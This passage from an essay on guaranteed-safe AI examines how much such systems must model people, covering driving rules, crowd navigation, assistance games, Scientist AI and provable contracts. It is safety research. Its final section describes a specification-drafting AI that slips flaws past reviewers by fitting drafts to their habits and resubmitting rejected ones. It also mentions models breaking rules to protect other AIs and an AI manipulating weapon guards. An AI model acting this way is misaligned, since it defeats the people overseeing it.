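B is the assumption about the other driver and that driver's car. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², the safe distance is 22 metres if B is 8 m/s², 27 metres if B is 10 m/s², and 47 metres if the front car might stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an unlimited B would mean treating every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. A low B keeps traffic moving, but the proof fails if the driver in front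 brakes harder than B.

They want regulators to set these numbers, because the numbers determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. This complicates the division in which people settle acceptable risk in the specification and the world model only describes facts. Someone who reviewed only the specification, "never cause a collision", would miss the decision about B.

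*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. It proves that cars following the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of travel, and it carries the proof over to executable code. It also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how well a simulation agrees with it. This work makes the mathematics of RSS more trustworthy, but no proof can establish how hard drivers brake.

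RSS treats pedestrians the same way but with different numbers. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of half a second and a maximum acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The pedestrian then moves 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so the car only has to be able to stay half a metre away. By this rule, the pedestrian 3 metres from the path would not slow the car.

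The rule is so much more permissive because it assumes that the pedestrian also reacts to the danger and stops. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may even assume that they will stay on the pavement. If they step out too late for the car to stop, RSS does not hold the car responsible. RSS therefore keeps cars moving partly by assuming that people protect themselves, and it represents this substantial assumption about human behaviour with a few parameters.

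### The freezing robot

Robots in crowds have the same difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described what they called the freezing robot problem, in which a robot's surroundings get so complicated that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

Trautman and Krause argued that freezing has little to do with uncertainty about where people will go. Uncertain forecasts can block every route, because the area each person might occupy spreads until the areas overlap. But as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains their point, a robot that knew everyone's exact path could still freeze if it had no model of cooperation. If a row of people is walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor towards the robot, a perfect forecast of how they would walk without the robot there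 shows no gap, even though they would make one when they saw the robot.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria. Over about three months they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

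One planner forecast each person's path separately and then searched for a way through. It was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. It planned as though nobody could see the robot, and the robot tended to creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough.

Another planner modelled cooperation. It gave each person a probability distribution over paths, treated the robot as a member of the crowd, and lowered the probability of any combination of paths in which two members came too close. It then found the most probable combination and moved the robot along its path in that combination. This planner was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs. A simpler version without information about which counter people were heading for was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so modelling cooperation mattered more than modelling goals.

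The researchers also built a cautious planner that went straight ahead only when it calculated that a collision was unlikely. It was always safe, but it stopped moving above 0.55 people per square metre.

An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd, and above 0.8 people per square metre the cooperative planner usually failed too. The comparison is still strong, since the planners were tested in the same cafeteria and the difference was large. The result is awkward for anyone who wants guarantees, because the planner that could handle a crowd had none, and 19% is far above any limit that people would accept in a specification. The later *Frozone* (2020) presents a method that makes robots freeze less often, but concedes that they cannot avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

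A nondeterministic model can represent cooperation only by excluding uncooperative behaviour from the set of behaviours it allows. An engineer who wants a certified robot to cross that cafeteria must explicitly assume that people will step aside. Refusing to make such assumptions reduces performance, which is also a general objection to the approach.

### Adding probabilities

A probability model lets the engineer include uncooperative people without making the verifier reject every action. Suppose one in 50,000 pedestrians standing 3 metres from the path would step out and be hit by a car passing at 8 m/s. The probability of a collision per pass is then within the limit of 1 in 10,000 in Dalrymple's harm formula, so the verifier can let the car proceed.

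But the limit has to state the period it covers. A car that passes 100 such pedestrians a day makes 36,500 passes a year, and the chance of at least one collision in that time is about 52%. A specification that seemed strict for a single pass would therefore allow an intolerable risk over a year.

Software that calculates such limits is well established. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a review of the field, describes a shift from checking finished systems to generating policies that meet a specification by construction. It mentions robots working near people as a case where these guarantees can be critical.

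Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026), in *FormIDEAble*, apply this to a rescue robot in an evacuation. When the robot finds someone who has fallen, it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a professional rescuer. A learned predictor estimates how likely the survivor is to agree, from cues such as demographic information and what the person says. (The underlying theory is that survivors are more willing to help when they have come to see themselves as part of a group.) The solver then looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost for which

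P(help arrives and cost ≤ B) ≥ p

where B might be the longest acceptable wait (it has nothing to do with braking here) and p is the required probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that help must arrive within 5 minutes with at least 90% probability. A professional will manage this 95% of the time, but professionals are scarce, so the solver is heavily penalised for calling one. A survivor who agrees will help at once, but if they refuse, it will be too late to call anyone else. The solver will therefore ask the survivor only if the predicted chance of agreement is at least 90%. If the predictor gives 92% when only 70% of people would agree in thick smoke, the plan will appear to meet the 90% requirement, but the fallen person will have only a 70% chance of timely help.

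Lestingi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds under the assumptions encoded in the model. They have tested the system only in simulated evacuations and estimate the probability of meeting the requirement by statistical sampling. They retrain the predictor when its accuracy drops.

Unlike a top walking speed, this model gives the solver an estimate of who is likely to say yes. That is harmless when the solver can only choose whether to ask. But if engineers added data on how the answer depends on the wording of the request, the same optimisation would search for the most persuasive wording, because the mathematics does not distinguish between predicting compliance and producing it.

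### Sets of probabilities

Nobody knows that the frequency is exactly 1 in 50,000, so a world model can contain a set of probability distributions, as the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows. The engineer might include every frequency from zero to 1 in 12,500, and the verifier has to use the highest. The car still passes, since 1 in 12,500 is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. If the set went up to 1 in 5,000, the car would have to wait.

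A set of probability distributions combines the two earlier representations. If the set contains a single distribution, it is an ordinary probability model. If it contains every distribution, including one in which the pedestrian is certain to step out, it is as demanding as nondeterminism. Between these extremes, an engineer can use exact probabilities where there is good data and ranges where there isn't. Economists call uncertainty that can't be quantified Knightian, after Frank Knight, and Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to handle it as well as ordinary probabilities. Her 2026 thesis sets out a plan to extend verification from probabilistic models to these "imprecise" ones, and lists robots in human environments among the possible applications.

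The approach is attractive because engineers must state how much they don't know. But they still have to choose the limits of the range, and a range wide enough to satisfy a sceptic may make the robot freeze again.

### Learning how people behave

When people cannot write the numbers by hand, algorithms can learn them. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, study cars in which a human driver and an automated system share control. They simulate the driver and use an algorithm to extract a small state machine, which describes the driver's possible states and what leads from one to another. They then treat driving as a game between the automation and this simplified driver, and a program checks whether the automation has a strategy that is safe against every move the simplified driver can make.

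If it has none, engineers can refine the driver model or change what the automation controls. The result is readable, unlike a neural network, and the researchers have applied it to a simplified driving case. The refinement step is risky, however, because an engineer who refines the driver model only when the proof fails will tend to end up with one that makes the proof easy.

Another method, conformal prediction, keeps the opaque predictor and measures its errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains how planners use it. Suppose engineers have 99 recorded walks that the predictor was not trained on. For each walk, they note the greatest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. They sort these 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres. With a probability of at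 least 95%, the next pedestrian will stay within 0.8 metres of the predicted position for the whole walk, so the car keeps an extra 0.8 metres from the predicted path.

The method works for any predictor, however bad, because a worse predictor gets a larger margin. But a 95% guarantee allows 1 failure in 20, far more than 1 in 10,000. To reach 1 in 10,000, engineers would need at least 9,999 recorded walks, and with exactly that many the margin would be the largest error among them. The guarantee also requires the new pedestrian to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that nothing makes the new case systematically different.

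Optimisation can break that condition by itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, warns that errors build up over long imagined sequences of events, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 1,000 plans each carry a real 1% risk of collision, and the predictor gets 995 of them right but puts the other five at 0.1%. If the specification allows a risk of up to 0.2%, only the five misjudged plans will be certified.

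This resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about inspectors, except that the errors are about behaviour rather than errors of judgement, and it requires no information about anyone's approval. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a warehouse robot, trained mainly in one corridor, that finds a shortcut its world model predicts to be safe. Forklifts use the shortcut and could hit the robot, but the robot has hardly ever been there and has not seen them. The paper proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data about them.

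### People who respond to the machine

People adapt to what the system does, whereas forklift traffic carries on regardless of what the model predicts about it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a circular dependency in which the car's plan depends on the safety margin, the margin depends on how pedestrians behave, and how pedestrians behave depends on the car's plan. Records of people crossing in front of a slow car therefore don't show what they will do when it accelerates.

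Some current systems are clearly vulnerable to this problem. The method in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) could in theory take the robot's actions into account, but its current pedestrian model comes from recordings with no robot in them. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses the problem by simulating how people would respond to each new plan and recalculating the margin. Its guarantee therefore depends on the simulated people responding as real people do.

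Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained in 2017 why that is hard to establish. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving policy to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the policy, and once in 100 million times the new version makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may contain nothing about how drivers react to that move, because the old policy never made it. So a simulator's accuracy for one policy is no evidence of its accuracy for the new policies that a solver is designed to propose.

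Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fix this problem by changing the plan in small steps. They assume that a change in the car's controls shifts a pedestrian's path by at most a proportional amount. If each 1 m/s² of change in planned acceleration can shift the pedestrian by at most half a metre, a plan that differs by 0.4 m/s² needs an extra 0.2 metres, so the margin grows from 0.8 to 1 metre. The car drives the new plan, and engineers record what pedestrians do and recalculate the margin before the next change. The process has to start from a margin already known to be safe, such as 2 metres.

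The researchers believe these are the first valid safety guarantees for such settings, and they demonstrated the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter. Its weak point is the assumption that reactions are proportionate. A slightly slower car may change whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses or waits, which suddenly shifts the pedestrian's path by several metres.

Habits also change over months. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them. Suppose drivers learn that an RSS car always leaves a 22-metre gap and always gives way, so they start cutting in twice as often. This would invalidate a proof based on the old frequency of cutting in, but not the RSS proof, which doesn't use a frequency. The RSS car would just brake more.

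A set of allowed behaviours therefore remains reliable as people form new habits if its limits reflect what people are able to do, rather than what they usually do. The 1.5 m/s limit for the pedestrian reflects what people usually do, and it might fail precisely because the cars are safe. People who have learned that the cars always stop for them have less reason to be careful about stepping out.

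### How quickly the assurance runs out

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a faulty world model by multiplying the assurance by (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the probability that the model is wrong at each step and n is the number of steps. This reduction is especially severe for models of people. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the assurance after 10,000 steps is 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A controller that takes ten steps a second reaches that point in less than 17 minutes. Keeping the assurance at 99% over those 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million, and even then the assurance would fall to 42% over a full day.

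The 37% is a lower bound because it counts every error in the model as a violation of the specification, although most errors would probably do no harm. For example, a pedestrian who exceeds the assumed speed limit while walking away from the road endangers nobody. But the formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only that the overall chance of an error at each step is at most ε, they can claim at most 1 − nε, which is zero after 10,000 steps.

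Engineers also need a value for ε, which for a set of allowed behaviours is the chance that somebody does something outside the set. They can estimate it by watching people, but showing that it is as low as one in a million takes millions of observations, and people may change in the meantime.

Deploying the system for shorter periods helps only if engineers correct the model between deployments. If they verify the car again every 15 minutes against the same model, the probabilities multiply to the same overall probability by the evening.

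Monitoring helps if it leaves time to act. Suppose the verifier has certified the car to pass at 8 m/s on the assumption that nobody walks faster than 1.5 m/s, and a pedestrian sets off at 2 m/s. If the car can still stop, the monitor hands control to the backup, which brakes the car. If the pedestrian sets off just after the car has passed the last point at which it could stop, the monitor still detects the error, but the pedestrian reaches the car's path about 0.2 seconds before the back of the car clears it.

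## Where do other guaranteed-safe proposals put the model of people?

Much of the appeal of using a pedestrian's top walking speed is that it gives a solver almost no information about how people think. Other guaranteed-safe proposals would give an AI system far more information about people, and some would give it less. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and Christian Szegedy co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, and the paper lists their separate proposals as central examples of the approach. Russell's proposal requires a human model, while Szegedy's is meant to keep information about people out of the training data altogether.

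### Assistance games

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants AI systems to start out uncertain about what people want and to learn it from what people do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Russell co-wrote, turned this idea into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now call it an assistance game. Both players act in the same world and receive the same reward at each step:

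R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of θ and updates it by watching the human act.

In their example, the two players make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. A robot that sees two staples can infer that θ is between 0 and 1/3, or 1/6 on average. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples.

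A human who understands this has a reason to teach the robot. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, for a total of 46.92, and to one of each by making the mixed batch, for a total of 51. Choosing one of each therefore loses the human 0.02 on the first move but gains about 4 overall.

The robot can only draw these conclusions if it has a model of how people turn their wishes into actions, and this human model is the core of the system. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, state that solving an assistance game requires a model that can predict how a human will respond to the AI's actions. They built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told what it should look like, even though there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

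A standard learning algorithm failed because most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the player's next moves and the likely rewards, and a search to plan from those predictions. Working with a simulated player, this assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158. Real people also needed fewer actions with its help and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. If a player knocked one block off a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks.

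That is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it comes with no guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the natural specification would be for the AI to be provably beneficial to the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a result in this direction for a game that the two players repeat many times. In the long run, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists doubt.

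The conditions are demanding, because the human, like the assistant, has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and the assistant has to see the true reward after every round. The human's preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, which excludes cases where the assistant changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

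### Can behaviour reveal what someone wants?

Assistance games inherit a difficulty from inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Suppose a resident shuts the bedroom window whenever a night train approaches. They may want quiet and act sensibly, they may love the noise and reliably do the opposite of what would please them, or they may have no preference and shut the window out of habit. All three explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish them.

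*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

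Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, doesn't help here. If a reversed planner is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the person's wishes and their way of pursuing them leaves the behaviour unchanged. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, since it adds only two minus signs. The explanation from habit is simpler than either, because it only has to describe what the person does, not their biases. An algorithm that looks for the shortest explanation will therefore tend to miss the reasonable one.

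Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to build in normative assumptions, which are claims about people's rewards or planning that no observation could establish. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Any model that engineers can write will therefore be partly wrong. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people put extra weight on the immediate present. According to Skalse and Abate, earlier experiments found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward,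 and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

One reply is that people can help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. Two blocks already stand in a column. The next block can go on top or at the side if the person wants an L, but it must go at the side if they want the other shape. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the goal is an L, and the person, who wants the other shape, puts a block at the side.

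A robot that assumes the person is working alone expects this move half the time from someone who wants an L and every time from someone who wants the other shape. Its belief in the other shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it goes on to build an L, and no move by the person could have prevented this. But if the robot assumes that the person is trying to teach it, it can reason that someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, which would have left no doubt. The block at the side is then enough to show that the person wants the other shape.

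Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a limited class of games. It handles ambiguity between goals well, but it doesn't show that the person is a sensible teacher. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption has to come from outside the data. It also takes more human modelling, because the robot now simulates a person who is simulating a simpler robot, which simulates a person working alone.

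davidad gave his reason for taking a different route when he answered the question of whether his plan was basically Russell's. He saw a lot of similarity, and had come to agree with Russell that formal models of the real world could be good enough. But he preferred to learn what people want mainly through conversation, with the results in a form that people can read in full. He thought this would be enough because success at the present stage of history "does not require loading very much of human values" into an AI system. In the long run he expected that something more like Russell's ambition would be necessary.

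Conversation still has the identifiability problem, because speech is behaviour and a person could in principle always say the opposite of what they want. But it makes the normative assumption short and visible, namely that whatever people read and accept counts as what they want. A resident can dispute a limit of 50 decibels without understanding an inference algorithm.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes an AI system that answers questions without pursuing any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this "Scientist AI", which generates causal theories to explain what it observes, then uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the idea further at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

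This system would contain a great deal of information about people, because its central component, the Predictor, is supposed to forecast how they plan, deceive and pursue their aims. Bengio and colleagues worry that a language model trained to continue human text may learn to imitate human drives as well as predict them. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such imitation could explain why some current models break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

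The remedy begins with the training data. If a railway company writes that its night trains stay below 50 decibels, an ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI's data would record only that the company made the claim, with the source and date. The Predictor has to consider "the trains stay below 50 decibels" as one hypothesis that might explain why the company made the claim. Direct measurements, program runs and proofs may be recorded as facts.

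Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, and the company would certainly assert it if it were true but would also assert it 80% of the time if it were false. The company's claim then raises the probability only to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. The 80% is a small human model, since it describes how a company behaves when the truth is inconvenient. This knowledge of people is therefore part of the world model, and the Predictor uses it to discount what people say.

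The Predictor would handle preferences in the same way. It would treat "Red is the best colour" as a record that somebody said so, which is evidence about that person and gives the system no reason to favour red. It would also treat moral claims this way, and Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the system will find the moral truth. People therefore still have to decide which harms matter and how much risk to accept. A separate program, called a scaffold, uses those decisions. Before installing a software patch, for instance, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the patch is to cause particular harms, and it does not install the patch if the risk exceeds a threshold.

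The Predictor's training also differs from methods that reward an AI system for pleasing people. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers are not allowed to reward or select it for the effects of its answers. This directly addresses Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits. The Predictor might forecast exactly which transit designs the city's inspectors would approve, but its training would never favour an answer because inspectors liked it.

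The guarantee is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified harm with more than a set probability even behind the safety check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by training score. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. In a hypothetical case where R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

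They expect R to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. For example, to help someone build a weapon, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger at many successive steps while staying accurate elsewhere. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. The bound does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, or the safety of any agent built around the Predictor.

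Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about unexpected agents applies here too. A part of the Predictor with its own goals might answer accurately until a lie would serve those goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would still have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors. They also want the system to explain its answers through statements in ordinary language whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, which would make a hidden aim harder to conceal. But they acknowledge that a neural network could contain beliefs it never puts into words.

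The mathematics is useful because it reduces a vague worry to two quantities, but the claim that those quantities are small rests on argument rather than proof. The proposal also specifies what sorting the training data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. If the sorting fails, the Predictor may learn to imitate people.

### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, say much less about people in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful hardware to run only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Their examples include a graphics chip that will not run any program without such a proof and a plane that will not fly into buildings. Secure hardware would check each sensitive action against a formal rule, which they call a provable contract, before allowing it.

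These rules can often replace a difficult question about minds with an easy one about credentials. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro want to stop armies of persuasive bots from manipulating the media. A rule against manipulation would need a description of how persuasion works. They propose requiring proof that an account belongs to a human, which needs no such description. A human could still post propaganda written by a machine.

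In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people still write the specifications, with help from AI. Contracts that govern other contracts could set voting rules for changing them, and a top-level one might encode basic human values. The values are therefore part of the specification, as in Safeguarded AI, but Tegmark and Omohundro give no comparable account of how to elicit them.

They also treat people as a security weakness. They would put a nuclear weapon's launch conditions into tamper-resistant hardware, because an advanced AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail the staff who guard the weapon. This deals with manipulation by removing people from the launch decision. But people would still vote on changes to the rules, so an AI system could manipulate the voters instead.

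The deployed software would also usually be ordinary code rather than a neural network. AI would discover a useful algorithm, and other AI tools would rewrite it as code that a verifier can handle. If this worked, a program for driving a train would not have to contain everything the AI that discovered its algorithm had learned from human writing. Any human model that the task did require would at least be in code that auditors could inspect.

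Tegmark and Omohundro promise more than the other proposals, arguing that an AI system cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. They even argue that only proof will work. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. They reason that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful enough AI may find. This shows that if a computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists, but not that anyone could find the proof in time.

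The harder problem is writing the specifications. "Don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, unlike a rule that nobody may log in without valid credentials. Even Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement that a machine make only molecules that are provably safe for humans depends on a detailed model of the human body, even if not of the mind. They reply that there is plenty to do before anyone faces the hardest specifications, and they would start by securing nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and the supply of advanced chips. That order is reasonable and may make catastrophes much less likely, but it postpones the question of how to specify what people value.

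Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to extend the proofs to sensors and processors and to have devices erase their secret keys if the devices are tampered with.

### A reasoner that reads only mathematics

Szegedy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2024 paper while at the AI company xAI, proposed the system that comes closest to avoiding human models. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, developers would train an expert-level reasoner only on the literature of mathematics and computer science. It would never learn to talk with people about other subjects. It could only submit formal statements and proofs to a checker and add the accepted ones to a library.

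In each round of training, one model translates a statement from a paper into formal language, and another searches for a proof. A proof doesn't show that the translation was right. If the first model turns "there are infinitely many primes" into "there are infinitely many numbers", the second will prove it at once. So the system accepts a translation only if the formal statement is also useful for proving whatever the original helped to prove. The mistranslation fails this test because it doesn't help prove later theorems about primes. Accepted translations and successful proofs become training data for the next round.

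The guarantee covers only the proofs, which are correct if the checker is correct. It does not extend to the world, because the reasoner has no world model beyond the formulas it receives. Szegedy's proposal therefore designs only the part of a guaranteed-safe system that finds proofs, and other people or machines have to supply the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues think the narrow training would limit the reasoner's potential to seek power, because it would not expose the reasoner to any action that meaningfully influences the real world.

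The separation is imperfect because computer science includes research on how people use software, how attackers trick them, and how to train assistants that please them. A reasoner that had read all of it would have read the papers on assistance games. Developers could filter these subjects out, but they would have to decide which work counts as mathematics and which is about people. The plan also uses capable language models to index the literature and make the first translations. If those models have learned from general text, their output may pass some knowledge of people to the reasoner.

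The restricted channel offers some protection even if the filtering fails. A reasoner that has learned a few facts about psychology cannot use them to get a false proof past a program that only checks whether each step follows. But people eventually take its theorems out of the library and have to decide which to act on. This also leaves open whether developers today could build a strong enough solver from such narrow material.

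The table compares the four proposals with Safeguarded AI, starting with the one that relies most on a human model.

| Proposal | What the system knows about people | Where that knowledge sits | What the guarantee covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | How wishes turn into actions | At the centre, in the AI that acts | Benefit to the human, if the behaviour model is right | Behaviour alone cannot reveal wishes |
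| Scientist AI | How people speak, plan and deceive | In the Predictor's world model | A low chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor | The bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured |
| Safeguarded AI | What people say they want, and some of how they behave | Mostly in the AI that helps write specifications; some in the world model | The system meets its specification in the world model | Specifications can be wrong, and the solver may start with knowledge of people |
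| Provably compliant systems | Very little beyond credentials and votes | In contracts that people write | Hardware and code obey their rules | The rules may not cover the harms that matter |
| Mathematics-only reasoner | Only what leaks in from technical papers and other models | Ideally nowhere | Proofs are correct | It needs others to supply the specification and world model |

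## Can an AI that drafts specifications sway the people who approve them?

An AI that drafts specifications can probably sway the people who approve them, and the proof would not reveal it. The proof establishes that a system meets its specification. The verifier has no access to the intention behind the specification, so it cannot detect that the specification omits part of it.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *claimcheck* with a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. To measure the problem, they used 182 small examples in which the English description deliberately did not match the formal contract, which states what a program needs and what it guarantees. All 182 still passed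 verification.

In the Safeguarded AI design, the approvers are responsible for catching such mistakes. They read drafts written by an AI system, perhaps after a long conversation with it, and they may approve a bad draft for several reasons.

### Four routes to a bad approval

The simplest case is an honest mistranslation. Engineers often write requirements about time in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The formula "quiet" on its own applies only to the first moment. Protecting the resident beside the transit line all night requires "always quiet". If the elicitor leaves out "always", the specification requires the trains to be quiet only at 11 p.m., the first moment, and allows any amount of noise afterwards.

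A formula can also be true only because its condition is never met, since logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Suppose the noise limit applies to every window with a working microphone, which sounds sensible because nobody can enforce a limit without measurements. If the microphones in the world model switch off at 11 p.m. to save their batteries, the limit covers no window at night, so a night timetable full of 90-decibel freight trains meets it.

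The wording of a draft specification sometimes suits the reviewer better than it serves the specification's purpose. Suppose a reviewer always checks the number in a noise limit but seldom looks up how the draft defines "noise". A draft that sets the limit at 45 decibels instead of 50, but defines noise as the average over the night, will please this reviewer. It would also allow an 80-decibel train to pass for a few seconds at 3 a.m. if the rest of the night is quiet. A drafting system can produce such a draft without aiming to deceive. If developers train it on which drafts reviewers accepted, it may learn the reviewer's habit along with everything else that predicts acceptance.

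Finally, the system can revise and resubmit a draft each time a reviewer rejects it, and each flawed version gives the reviewer another chance to miss something. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes the same problem in debugging, where it arises even with systems that contain no human model.

### How many bad drafts would get through?

To illustrate how much these routes could matter, suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are flawed. If reviewers approve all 950 good drafts and miss 10% of the flawed ones, they approve 5 flawed drafts, or about 0.5% of all approved specifications.

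Now suppose the system has tailored its flawed drafts to the reviewers, who then approve 80% of them, or 40 drafts. The flawed share rises to about 4%.

Resubmission does almost as much damage without any fitting. A reviewer with a 10% miss rate has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of catching ten flawed drafts in a row, so there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If each of the 50 flawed drafts comes back in a new flawed version until it passes or has failed ten times, reviewers approve about 33 of them, and the share is 3.3%.

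That calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, which is realistic only if the flaw is somewhere new in each version or each version goes to a new reviewer. Someone who spots a missing "always" once will probably spot it again. But a system that learns from each rejection can succeed more often than the calculation predicts, because it finds out which flaws this reviewer notices.

### How well do people read formal specifications?

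A 10% miss rate may be optimistic. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested the common claim that formal specifications let people see what a robot will do. Of the 25 papers they found making such claims, none had tried its specifications on anyone but its authors.

Sixty-two adults then judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which stood still. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for stating limits on measured quantities over stretches of time. For each one, the participant decided whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

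Participants were right 45% of the time on average, when guessing among three answers would give 33%. Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a single losing plan was enough to make a specification invalid. A bias towards approval is a serious weakness in someone who approves specifications. But the error rate is not the rate at which participants missed invalid specifications, because someone who rejected a specification for the wrong reason also counted as wrong.

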